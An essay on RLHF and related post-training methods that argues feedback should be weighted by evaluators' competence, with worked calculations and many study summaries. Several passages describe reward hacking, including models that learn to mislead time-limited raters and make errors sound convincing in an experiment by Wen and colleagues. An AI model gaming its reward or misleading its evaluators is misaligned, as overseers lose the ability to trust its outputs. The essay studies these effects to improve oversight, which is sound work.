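# Matching feedback on AI outputs to evaluators who can detect the errors

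## How human judgements become training signals

Large language models acquire most of their knowledge by learning to predict the next word in a very large body of text. After this training, they can continue text fluently but don't reliably do what users ask. Developers therefore train them further, in a stage called post-training, much of which relies on judgements of the model's answers. An evaluator, which can be a person or a program, marks an output as better or worse, and the training makes outputs of the better kind more likely. An evaluator that cannot detect the errors in an answer may reward that answer.

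One user asks an AI for a proof that the average of two positive numbers is never smaller than the square root of their product. Another asks for a new draft of an indemnity clause, the part of a contract in which one party promises to cover the other's losses. A third pastes in an article and asks for a summary in exactly three bullet points.

A proof may start from the inequality it should establish and derive something obviously true, but a reader without mathematical training will see only tidy algebra. A mathematics undergraduate would probably catch the error. Errors in a redrafted indemnity clause are harder to catch. The new version can read more cleanly than the original but omit the cap on what the supplier must pay, and it takes a lawyer who works with such contracts to notice the omission and judge how much it matters. Anyone can check that a summary has three bullets, as can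 a few lines of code, but only someone who has read the article can judge whether the summary is fair.

### From comparisons to a score

The standard way to use such judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Hired evaluators first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts as demonstrations, and the model learned to imitate them.

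Demonstrations are expensive, and for many requests people recognise a good answer more easily than they write one. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, illustrates this with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. Most readers can pick a favourite, whether or not they could have written it. The next step is therefore to collect preference comparisons, which are judgements that one of two outputs is better. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give a typical pair of answers to a student who asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. One offers a polite apology with a new deadline, and the other advises the student to say they were busy and that professors have to deal with it. Nearly any adult can label that pair correctly.

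Ouyang and colleagues asked their evaluators to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. This is quicker than collecting pairs one at a time, because a ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36. The evaluators were about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and skill at spotting harmful outputs. The test did not measure knowledge of any particular subject.

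A reward model turns these choices into numbers. To build one, developers take a language model, strip off the final layer that would choose the next word, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single score, r, for a given prompt and answer. The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

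The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the reward model gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 0.5, the difference is 1.5. σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the formula predicts that evaluators will choose A about 82 times in 100. Equal scores give even odds. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change the prediction, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

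Training adjusts the reward model so that the evaluators' choices become more probable under the formula. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to that choice. In the example, it is 0.20 if the evaluator chose A and 1.70 if the evaluator chose B. The resulting change in the scores is proportional to the probability that the model gave to the other choice, which is 0.18 if the evaluator chose A and 0.82 if the evaluator chose B. A label that contradicts the current scores thus changes them about four and a half times as much as one that agrees with them. This is desirable when the contradicting label is right, but the change is just as large when the label comes from an evaluator who missed the flaw in B.

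Zeng and colleagues derive the formula from a model of how people make mistakes, in which the evaluator perceives the quality of each answer plus a random error and picks the answer with the larger total. If the errors are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution, the chance of picking A is exactly σ(r(A) − r(B)). In this model, mistakes are common when two answers are close in quality and become rare as the difference grows. This fits the goldfish poems and the email to the professor, but it fits the proof poorly. A proof with a fatal gap is far worse than a sound one, yet an untrained reader may do no better than chance at telling them apart, or worse if the flawed proof is smoother to read.

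The evaluators who supplied Ouyang and colleagues with training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Reward models trained on some of these evaluators' choices predicted that group's choices with 72.4% accuracy and other evaluators' choices with 69.6% accuracy, so the scores carry over to new people of a similar kind. But agreement measures consistency rather than correctness, because two evaluators who both miss an error also agree.

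### From the score to the language model

Once the reward model exists, the training loop needs no further human input. The language model writes an answer to a prompt, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm, in this case proximal policy optimisation, then adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Any errors the reward model learned from the evaluators can therefore affect its scores across the whole set.

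The quantity that the loop maximises, on average over prompts and answers, is

r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π is the language model under training and π₀ is the same model before this stage began. The second term penalises the model for drifting from π₀. If the model has become ten times as likely to give a certain answer as before, the logarithm is 2.3, and with β at 0.1 that answer needs an extra 0.23 in reward to offset the penalty.

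The penalty is needed because the reward model measures quality imperfectly, and a language model optimised hard enough against it will exploit its errors. This is called reward hacking, which means raising the score without improving what the score was meant to measure. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that good accuracy on existing comparisons does not rule it out. As training proceeds, the language model writes kinds of answer that were rare or absent in the reward model's training data, and the optimisation favours whichever of these the reward model overrates. Long-winded, repetitive answers are a familiar result.

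Training on human judgements still worked. Evaluators preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers 85% of the time over those of GPT-3, the model it started from. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original with 175 billion. On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, the InstructGPT models invented facts in 21% of answers, against 41% for GPT-3. Evaluators have the source text for these tasks, so a careful reader can catch an invention without special knowledge.

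Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. It uses the same Bradley-Terry formula, so it makes the same assumptions about how evaluators err.

### Programs, model judges and rubrics

The score in this loop can come from any procedure that assigns a number to an answer, not only from a model of human preferences. Developers now use several such procedures.

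When an output has a definite property to check, a program called a verifier can check it. Training on the verifier's results is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the reward is often simply 1 or 0. A verifier can compare the final answer to an arithmetic problem with the known solution, run code against tests, count bullet points, or confirm that a reply requested in lower case contains no capitals. It cannot check a proof this way, because a proof has no final answer to compare, though formal proof languages offer a way round this. Liu and colleagues add two cautions: on hard problems nearly every attempt may score zero, which leaves the model little to learn from, and a verifier measures only a narrow part of quality, which excludes tone, safety and helpfulness.

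A model judge is a language model used as an evaluator. It can compare two answers as a human would, or score a single one. An early example is Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022. In this method, a model guided by a written list of principles replaces the human evaluator in picking the better of two answers. Developers use model judges because they cost less than human evaluators. In statistical terms, as Liu and colleagues put it, the developer has replaced the probability that a human prefers answer A with the probability that a model does, and any bias or overconfidence in the judge passes into any model trained on its labels.

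A rubric is a written list of criteria, often weighted, against which an evaluator scores an output. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward as a weighted sum, r(x, y) = Σ wₖ · s(cₖ, x, y), where s is the score on criterion cₖ and wₖ is that criterion's weight. A rubric for the indemnity clause might give five points for keeping the cap on liability, three for excluding losses that the customer caused, and one for plain English. A redraft that keeps the cap and reads well but omits the exclusion earns six points out of nine. This result is easier to inspect than a bare score, but a judge, usually a model, still has to decide whether the redraft keeps the cap. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rubrics as strongly dependent on the quality of whatever does the checking. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based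 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the related point that training pushes the model to pass the rubric as the judge applies it, which may differ from achieving what the rubric was meant to reward.

### What developers use in 2026

All of these are commonly used, often in the same training pipeline. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) explains that they are mixed because preference-based reward models apply almost anywhere but need labels and are hard to inspect, while verifiable rewards are reliable but exist only where a machine can check the outcome.

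Developers still use human comparisons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its crowd workers, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data as part of the post-training set. It is difficult for outsiders to tell how much these comparisons matter relative to the other signals. Lambert considers collecting and processing such data the most opaque part of post-training.

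Developers who release their models' weights tend to publish more about their training. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes how NVIDIA trained a model with verifiable rewards in 21 environments at once, including mathematics, code, safety, chat and instruction following. Training in a single environment made the model markedly worse at other things. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes the successor, for which each training sample goes to the verifier or reward model for its environment. In competitive programming, the system compiles the model's code, runs it against tests and gives a reward of 1 for full credit and 0 for anything less. When NVIDIA trained a specialist model for reasoning, a model judge verified the answers in mathematics and science. For chat, a reward model compares each answer with a fixed answer from another strong model, and the reward is the mean of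 its scores on separate rubrics. The training data for chat includes newly collected preferences.

The Chinese company DeepSeek has gone further in reducing human involvement. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), rule-based verifiers and test cases cover the tasks that are easy to check. For the rest, DeepSeek has replaced the conventional reward model, which outputs a bare score, with rubrics. The model being trained also serves as the judge, with only a small set of human annotations. DeepSeek reports that this scoring is highly robust, but the model may also miss mistakes when judging that it cannot recognise when writing an answer.

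### One weight for every label

These pipelines already sort feedback by type of task, sending code to tests and conversation to a reward model, but they do not sort within the preference data. The formula that Ouyang and colleagues used to train their reward model gives equal weight to every prompt and to every comparison within a prompt's ranking. It has no term for who did the ranking, what that person knew or what kind of task it was.

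Liu and colleagues note that the standard model assumes all evaluators share one preference mechanism, so a comparison follows the same probabilities whoever makes it. Real evaluators differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency, and ignoring these differences can bias the reward model. Some statisticians have responded by adding a reliability parameter for each evaluator, which the basic Bradley-Terry model lacks.

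Suppose four evaluators compare a sound proof with a flawed one that reads more smoothly. A mathematician picks the sound proof, and three people without mathematical training pick the flawed one. The score difference (sound minus flawed) that best fits these four labels is log(1/3), or about −1.1, so the reward model scores the flawed proof higher and training pushes the language model towards it. If the same four people had been counting bullet points, a three-to-one vote would have been decent evidence, but standard preference training gives the vote the same weight in both cases.

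## What it means for an evaluator to be competent

Competence is an evaluator's ability to tell better outputs from worse ones on a given kind of task, above all by detecting errors, with a given amount of time and given aids. Someone who is competent at one task may not be competent at another. In the vote on the two proofs, the mathematician deserved more weight than the other three because only the mathematician could see the flaw. The mathematician would have no such advantage if the same four people judged the redrafted indemnity clause.

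Even within a profession, which evaluator is more competent depends on the error. Suppose a litigator reviews a redrafted clause on withholding tax, which a payer deducts from a payment and sends to the state. The litigator has learned from years of disputes to spot wording that two parties could read in opposite ways, but may not notice that the redraft makes the client cover a tax that the other party can later reclaim. A tax lawyer would probably notice that but might miss the ambiguous wording.

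### How detection varies

Some of the best measurements of how well reviewers detect errors come from medical journals. Schroter and colleagues inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers and sent them to about 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that the reviewers found on average between 2.58 and 3.0 of the nine major errors, so they missed at least two-thirds. They caught biased randomisation, a flawed way of assigning patients to treatments, more often than any other error. Training had little effect, according to the summary quoted on Chris Blattman's blog.

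Omissions are probably harder to catch than mistakes in the text. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from recorded consultations, explains that the clinician has to recognise that something is absent. The missing liability cap in the indemnity clause is an error of this kind, since every remaining sentence can be correct.

Workload also affects competence, for programs as well as people. Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, planted 450 errors in 150 academic papers and asked a language model to find them. It found 50% of them when it read one paper at a time, 60% in small batches and 2.8% in large ones. In the runs it completed, it found 75% of the absurd insertions but only half of the passages whose meaning the researchers had reversed.

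Training and a checklist can make up for a lack of seniority. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* compared journals' usual review with review by early-career researchers who had training and an online checklist tool. The early-career researchers were more accurate at detecting inadequate reporting in randomised trials. Inadequate reporting is a narrow kind of error that suits a checklist, so the result doesn't show that they are better reviewers in general.

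### Two rates instead of one

Competence on a given kind of error takes two numbers to describe. The miss rate is the share of real errors an evaluator fails to notice, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs the evaluator wrongly faults. If three people each check 100 redrafted clauses, ten of which have lost the liability cap, each person's miss rate is the share of those ten they overlook, and their false alarm rate is the share of the other 90 they wrongly report as missing the cap.

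| Evaluator | Errors missed (of 10) | Sound clauses faulted (of 90) | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 10 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Skims | 5 | 5 | 50% | 6% | 90% |
| Compares each clause with the original | 1 | 9 | 10% | 10% | 90% |

All three evaluators judge 90 clauses correctly, but the first evaluator is useless. Their accuracy doesn't show this because most of the clauses are sound. If half of the clauses had lost the cap, the same miss and false alarm rates would give accuracies of 50%, 72% and 90%.

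The miss rate m and the false alarm rate f also determine how well an evaluator compares a sound answer with a flawed one. Assume that the evaluator judges each answer independently, picks the one they didn't fault, and chooses at random if they faulted both or neither. The chance of picking the sound answer is then 1 − (m + f)/2, which again gives 50% for the person who approves everything, 72% for the skimmer and 90% for the person who compares each clause with the original. Real evaluators seldom break ties at random, and if they break them by style and the flawed answer reads better, the chance falls to (1 − m)(1 − f). That is 81% for the person who compares each clause, 47% for the skimmer, which is slightly worse than chance, and 0% for the person who approves everything.

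A stricter evaluator tends to miss fewer errors but wrongly reject more correct outputs, and a more lenient one does the reverse. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, measured both rates with 12 people who had teaching experience. A model judge scored teaching videos on points such as pacing and factual accuracy, and the researchers secretly altered some of its scores by two points or more on a five-point scale. The experts then rated their agreement with each score from 1 to 5. Counting a rating of 1 or 2 as a detection, they caught 44% of the altered scores and wrongly rejected 10% of the correct ones. Counting a 3 as well could have raised either figure but lowered neither. The experts caught 29% of the two-point alterations and 55% of the four-point ones.

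### Credentials, confidence and agreement

Developers and journals rarely know these rates, so they rely on substitutes, most commonly credentials. Alam and Patel (2015), in the *BMC Medicine* editorial *Peer review*, explain that the journal picks reviewers for their reputation and expertise, but concede that nobody has tested whether this produces good reviewing.

Evaluators who call themselves experts can be no more accurate than those who don't. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people decided whether the word "they" in a text was singular or plural. Crowd workers who described themselves as experts in English scored 68.5%, those who didn't scored 69.0%, and student annotators whom the researchers recruited locally scored 80.8%. The paper suggests that the recruitment platform had not made clear what expertise in English meant, so the result is stronger evidence against relying on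 self-declared expertise than against the value of knowing linguistics.

Real and relevant credentials are better evidence, but they don't guarantee that an evaluator will detect errors. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a study in which Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to correct the errors adequately. A medical licence shows that a doctor has the knowledge to recognise an error, but not that the doctor will notice it in a fluent draft.

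In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 papers on language processing. The papers frequently reported the annotators' expertise but often left out their training, how the researchers settled disagreements, and how far annotators agreed. These omissions were especially common when the task was to evaluate a model's output.

An evaluator's confidence is even weaker evidence of competence. On large batches, the model that Parekh and colleagues tested confidently listed errors it had made up, including a "telepathic squirrel" that appeared in none of the papers, instead of reporting that it had failed to finish.

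Agreement between evaluators can come from a shared habit, so it is less objective than it looks. Two raters who both like longer answers will agree on every pair in which one answer is clearly longer, even if neither has checked a fact. Shared ignorance has the same effect. One of the videos in the study by Dong and colleagues taught meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, and wrongly placed the copying of DNA in the first phase of division instead of before division begins. The model judge caught the mistake, but all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and only one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

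### Errors and differences of taste

Raters can disagree without either being incompetent. One may want two sentences on whether to give a gold or a silver necklace while another wants a page, and neither has missed anything. A rough way to tell whether a disagreement comes from a missed error or a difference in preference is to imagine showing each rater what the other noticed. A rater who had overlooked a gap in a proof would change their vote, while one who prefers short answers would still prefer them.

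In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people judged each pair of answers. Raters diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories in four classes: underspecified tasks, response style, refusals and errors. A disagreement could have several causes.

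| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Level of complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The remaining categories concern refusals, such as whether a model should have declined a request. One underspecified task was to pretend to be a database server. One answer introduced itself as a server and the other displayed a command prompt, and both are reasonable readings of the request. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preference rather than mistakes, and that it is therefore wrong to discard minority votes as noise.

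That is good evidence about disagreement but weaker evidence about how often raters miss errors. The sample contains only pairs on which raters disagreed, so an error that all of them missed would not appear in it. The researchers also had to notice an error themselves to count it. And raters who notice the same error may still disagree about how much it matters.

*Beyond Consensus* (2026) divides the causes differently, into the data, the task and the annotators, and separates systematic from random variation. A model can learn systematic variation, but such variation isn't always legitimate, because a rater who misses every gap in every proof also produces it.

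### What raters miss

Finding errors that a whole group of raters overlooks requires someone to check the answers more carefully than the raters did. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) did this for crowd workers in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*. In their first experiment, one group of workers marked ten kinds of error in model outputs, and another group gave the same outputs an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misstatements of the source lowered it much less, even though workers had noticed them.

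The second experiment tested whether tone affects whether people notice errors. The researchers gave the models a hidden instruction to answer either authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable, or cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Crowd workers marked the errors, and the researchers carefully checked a subset of 300 outputs. The table gives the share of outputs in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

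| Instruction to the model | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The researchers found the most factual errors in the assertive answers, where the workers marked the fewest. Even if every error the workers marked was real, they caught at most about 9% of the faulty assertive answers, compared with 21% of the faulty answers produced with no instruction and 57% of the faulty cautious ones. These figures are rough because the researchers checked only a subset and knew what they were testing, but those limitations don't easily explain such a large gap.

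Carelessness doesn't explain it well either. In the first experiment, workers gave the lower rating to answers written for a different prompt over 97% of the time. They also agreed fairly well about factual errors, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Lack of time is a more likely cause. Workers were supposed to look facts up, but the pay was £0.60 for a pair of answers and the median worker earned over £13 an hour, which implies about three minutes or less to check two answers for seven kinds of error.

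Workers also raised false alarms by marking answers as less factual when they were paired with the wrong prompt. The mismatch made the answers irrelevant but didn't make their facts any less accurate. A poor first impression probably affected the rest of the workers' judgement. But they gave assertive answers higher overall scores (a correlation of 0.68), so training on those scores could make a model sound more certain without making it right more often.

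Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, checked existing labels on a larger scale by running eight highly ranked reward models over Anthropic-HH, a widely used public set of human comparisons. None of the eight models agreed with the human label on 7.1% of the comparisons, and only one to three agreed on another 18.7%.

Reward models can be wrong too, so Yeh and colleagues had three people relabel 160 of the comparisons. Where all eight models and most of the new annotators rejected the original label, the researchers attributed 64% of cases to plain mislabelling. In one comparison where all eight models rejected the label, a user had asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the label favoured a reply that suggested asking the dog over one that suggested a bed and toys. Where the three new annotators disagreed, mislabelling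 accounted for only 2% of cases, and the usual causes were different criteria, different thresholds and subjective questions. Disagreement among raters was therefore a poor indicator of mislabelling.

If most readers miss an error, the eight reward models in the committee may have learned to miss it too, and may then all agree with a wrong label.

### Whether there is a preference to measure

The discussion so far has assumed that a rating expresses a settled judgement, whether right or wrong. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that it often doesn't. They draw on survey research going back to the 1960s, which found that people answer questions they have no opinion about, and that they form many other opinions only when asked.

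In PRISM, a dataset of ratings from 0 to 100, researchers found 683 cases in which one person had rated nearly the same exchange twice. In 136 of these, the two scores differed by at least 15 points. One person rated an exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 inconsistent cases with identical text and judged that 25 reflected no preference. They attributed another 14 to preferences the rater had constructed on the spot. For example, a neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model can seem balanced one day and evasive the next.

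A second dataset, PluriHarms, has people rate how harmful a request is. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. The two requests are equally dangerous, so at least one of those ratings is a mistake. An erratic score for "Hi there!" doesn't show that the rater missed an error, because there is little to get right about a greeting.

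Inconsistent raters in PluriHarms also tended to give lower harm ratings, and removing the most inconsistent ones changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues take this to mean that inconsistency biases the totals rather than averaging out. They may be right, but part of the pattern could arise because a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The filtered verdicts aren't necessarily more accurate, and the paper doesn't establish whether filtering would improve a reward model. It does answer the objection that these raters were simply inattentive, by noting that the inconsistencies persist among people who passed attention checks.

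In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to compare pairs of AI answers and then justify their choices. In 200 cases the page secretly displayed the answer the person had rejected, and participants missed 91% of these swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus, but then praised the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, as "specific and accurate". The page showed only one answer at a time and no label, so poor memory may explain part of the effect. Even so, a fluent justification is weak evidence that the rater detected anything. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) found that ratings also shift with what people believe the system can do.

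### How to measure competence

The most direct test is to plant errors and count how many an evaluator finds. Because the tester knows where the errors are, they can estimate both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. But the result holds only for errors that someone thought to plant. Dong and colleagues discarded any altered score that an expert could recognise as wrong only with knowledge from outside the video. This made the test fair, but it also removed the kind of error that all 12 experts missed in the meiosis lesson. Participants also knew that the AI could be wrong, which may have made them more watchful than usual. False alarm rates may also be overstated, because an evaluator who finds a real error that nobody planted is counted as raising a false alarm.

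Planted errors can also show that evaluators sometimes notice a problem without acting on it. The experts in that study revised their own scores in 21% of cases where the AI's score had been altered and in 17% of cases where it was correct. Training uses the final label, so an evaluator's doubt affects training only if it changes the label.

A developer can test evaluators with little extra effort by mixing a few questions with known answers into their ordinary work. These questions suit arithmetic or grammar better than contract drafting, where few questions have a single agreed answer. An evaluator can also be right for the wrong reason, for instance by approving a correct proof only because its conclusion is true. Easy questions mainly detect inattention. In a study by Hosking and colleagues, workers passed nearly every such check but still missed most of the factual errors.

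Repeating or rewording items exposes random clicking, missing opinions and sensitivity to wording without an answer key. It can't expose a stable mistake, since a rater who never notices a missing liability cap will approve the clause every time. It also doesn't show when two raters understand the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of one rater who consistently reads "helpful" as "informative" while another reads it as "emotionally supportive".

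Expert re-grading works on natural errors, so it is the closest to the real task. It is expensive, and any error the expert misses goes uncounted. Experts also disagree, as lawyers do about the same clause, so a single re-grader may record a personal preference as the truth.

*JuICE* (2026) reduces dependence on any one expert when identifying cultural and linguistic errors. Two native speakers mark suspected errors in each answer, language models propose others, and human validators then check the candidates. An error counts only if every validator accepts it. The models can therefore propose errors that the native speakers missed, but the rule excludes any error that only one validator can recognise.

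## The argument for making feedback depend on competence

A developer could measure every evaluator's miss rate and still treat all labels alike, on the assumption that mistakes cancel out in a large dataset. The case against doing so is a short argument:

1. Some errors are invisible to some evaluators.
2. Feedback from those evaluators doesn't penalise those errors.
3. Training makes whatever earns reward more likely.
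4. Training on such feedback can therefore make convincing errors more likely.

The conclusion is only that this can happen, which even the critics of the main experiment on the subject accept. They dispute how often it happens in ordinary training.

### Errors that nobody penalises

There is good evidence that evaluators overlook errors. Crowd workers caught at most about 9% of the faulty answers written in an assertive tone, and all 12 experts accepted the wrong account of meiosis. Automated verifiers miss errors too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of their mistakes. In one of these studies, researchers searched for wrong code changes that would still pass a benchmark's tests, and found one for 28.5% of the tasks they sampled.

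"Invisible" is often too strong, though, because the crowd workers would probably have found many of the errors they missed if they'd had more time. So an opponent can argue that developers should give raters better working conditions instead of replacing them. That is partly right, and it is why the definition of competence includes time and aids. But extra time does little for a reader who has never heard of a liability cap and so has no reason to look for one.

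A model isn't directly penalized for an error that no evaluator notices. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that developers can't, in general, discover such errors from the training data either, for example by looking for suspicious patterns in the rewards (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). If the verifier gives the same verdicts in a world where every answer it accepts is right and in a world where some are wrong, the model receives the same rewards and changes in the same way in both. The full training record, including every prompt, answer and parameter, then has the same distribution in both worlds. Any alarm computed from that record therefore goes off equally often whether or not there are errors, and collecting more verdicts from the same verifier doesn't help.

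This is a worst-case result, because it allows any of the accepted answers to be the wrong ones. Someone who knows contract law can rule out most of those possibilities, but only by using knowledge from outside the training record. A reward model might also penalise an error that nobody noticed in a particular answer, if enough raters noticed the same error in other answers. It is reasonable to hope for this with errors that raters catch fairly often, but much less so with errors they almost never catch.

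### How reward can rise while correctness falls

Training also rewards right answers, so accepting some errors doesn't determine what the model will learn. Suppose an evaluator accepts half of a model's answers, and a fifth of those are wrong. After more training, the evaluator accepts 60%, but two-fifths of those are wrong. The average reward has risen from 0.5 to 0.6, while the share of all answers that are both accepted and right has fallen from 40% to 36%.

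Moya and colleagues give the exact condition for this, assuming a fixed verifier that never rejects a right answer. If *a* is the share of answers that the verifier accepts and *h* is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, the share of right answers is *a*(1 − *h*). This share falls whenever *a* × (growth in *h*) is larger than (1 − *h*) × (growth in *a*).

Two effects change h. The first is that training reinforces accepted errors in proportion to how common they are, so common errors tend to become more common. The second depends on the features that right answers and accepted errors share. For example, a model that learns to write cleaner clauses may produce more clean clauses that keep the liability cap, and even more that omit it. This second effect can also favour the right answers, and h shrinks if it does so strongly enough to outweigh the first.

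The maths therefore shows only that the bad outcome can happen. The forum post *Counterarguing johnswentworth on RL from human feedback* makes the same objection more informally, arguing that whether models learn to deceive their raters depends on empirical facts.

### A polished draft with a hidden defect

A small calculation helps to show when to expect trouble. Suppose a lay rater compares two redrafts of the indemnity clause. One is polished but has lost the liability cap, and the other is plain but sound. The rater spots the missing cap with probability d and then picks the plain draft. Otherwise the rater goes by style and picks the polished draft with probability q. The polished draft wins with probability q(1 − d), so the sound draft wins with probability

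1 − q(1 − d)

Here 1 − d is the rater's miss rate, and the model leaves out false alarms. If q = 0.7 and d = 0.2, the sound draft wins 44% of the time.

Adding raters makes this worse. A majority vote of 11 independent raters picks the sound draft about 34% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 does so only about 11% of the time. Condorcet proved in 1785 that a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows if each voter is right more often than not. If each voter is wrong more often than not, it becomes less reliable. A single lawyer who shares the raters' taste for polish but spots the missing cap 90% of the time picks the sound draft 93% of the time.

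The sound draft wins more than half the time if q(1 − d) < 1/2. Dividing by q gives 1 − d < 1/(2q), so the detection rate has to exceed

d = 1 − 1/(2q)

For q = 0.7 the threshold is 29%, and for q = 0.9 it is 44%. It peaks at 50%, for a rater who always picks the polished draft after missing the defect. If style doesn't favour the defective draft (q = 0.5 or less), any detection rate above zero is enough. An evaluator who misses most defects can therefore still be useful, provided that the defective drafts aren't much more attractive.

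Training can also exaggerate a small bias. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 56–44 split in favour of the defective draft gives it a reward advantage of log(0.56/0.44), or 0.24. The model that maximises the training objective multiplies the starting odds of writing the defective draft rather than the other by e^(0.24/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With β = 0.1, a model that began by writing the two drafts equally often would end up writing the defective one about 11 times as often as the other, although the raters were almost evenly split. Real training usually stops short of the optimum, so the actual change would be smaller.

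The same arithmetic gives a good reason for optimism. Suppose the model can also write a draft that is both sound and as polished as the defective one. A rater comparing the two picks the sound draft after spotting the defect and otherwise chooses at random, so the sound draft wins with probability 0.2 + 0.8/2, or 60%. With β = 0.1, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the sound draft over the defective one by about 58. Raters who miss four defects in five are good enough here because the two drafts are equally polished. I expect trouble mainly where a sound answer is harder to make attractive, or where the model can't produce one, as with a proof it can't find.

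Of 101 raters, about 20 would notice the missing cap, and it is practically certain that at least one would, but the majority vote discards what they noticed. If the developer asked for objections as well as votes and had a lawyer check them, the same raters would be much more useful.

### An experiment with time-limited evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of whether this happens with real people, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models on two tasks for which they could determine the right answer independently. In the first, from the QuALITY dataset, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. In the second, from the APPS set of programming problems, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all the tests supplied with the problem (34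 on average).

For the questions, the researchers used two reward models. One was trained on human judgements of similar arguments, and the other on the general preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. For programming, they lacked enough human judgements to train a reward model. A pilot study had found that evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests. To imitate this, the researchers gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two simplest tests. The resulting verdicts correlated with those of human evaluators at 0.59, almost as strongly as the evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

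People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. For the questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per output and could consult the passage. For programming, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The researchers paid evaluators more for correct verdicts. They measured the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved, which they call the false positive rate. To make the comparison fair, they calculated it only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

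| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Miss rate before | Miss rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate, but evaluators approved their outputs more often. The miss rate rose by 24.1 points on the questions with the task-specific reward model and by 18.3 points on programming. Training lowered d, which the worked example treats as fixed, so a rater who is competent enough at the start of training may not be by the end.

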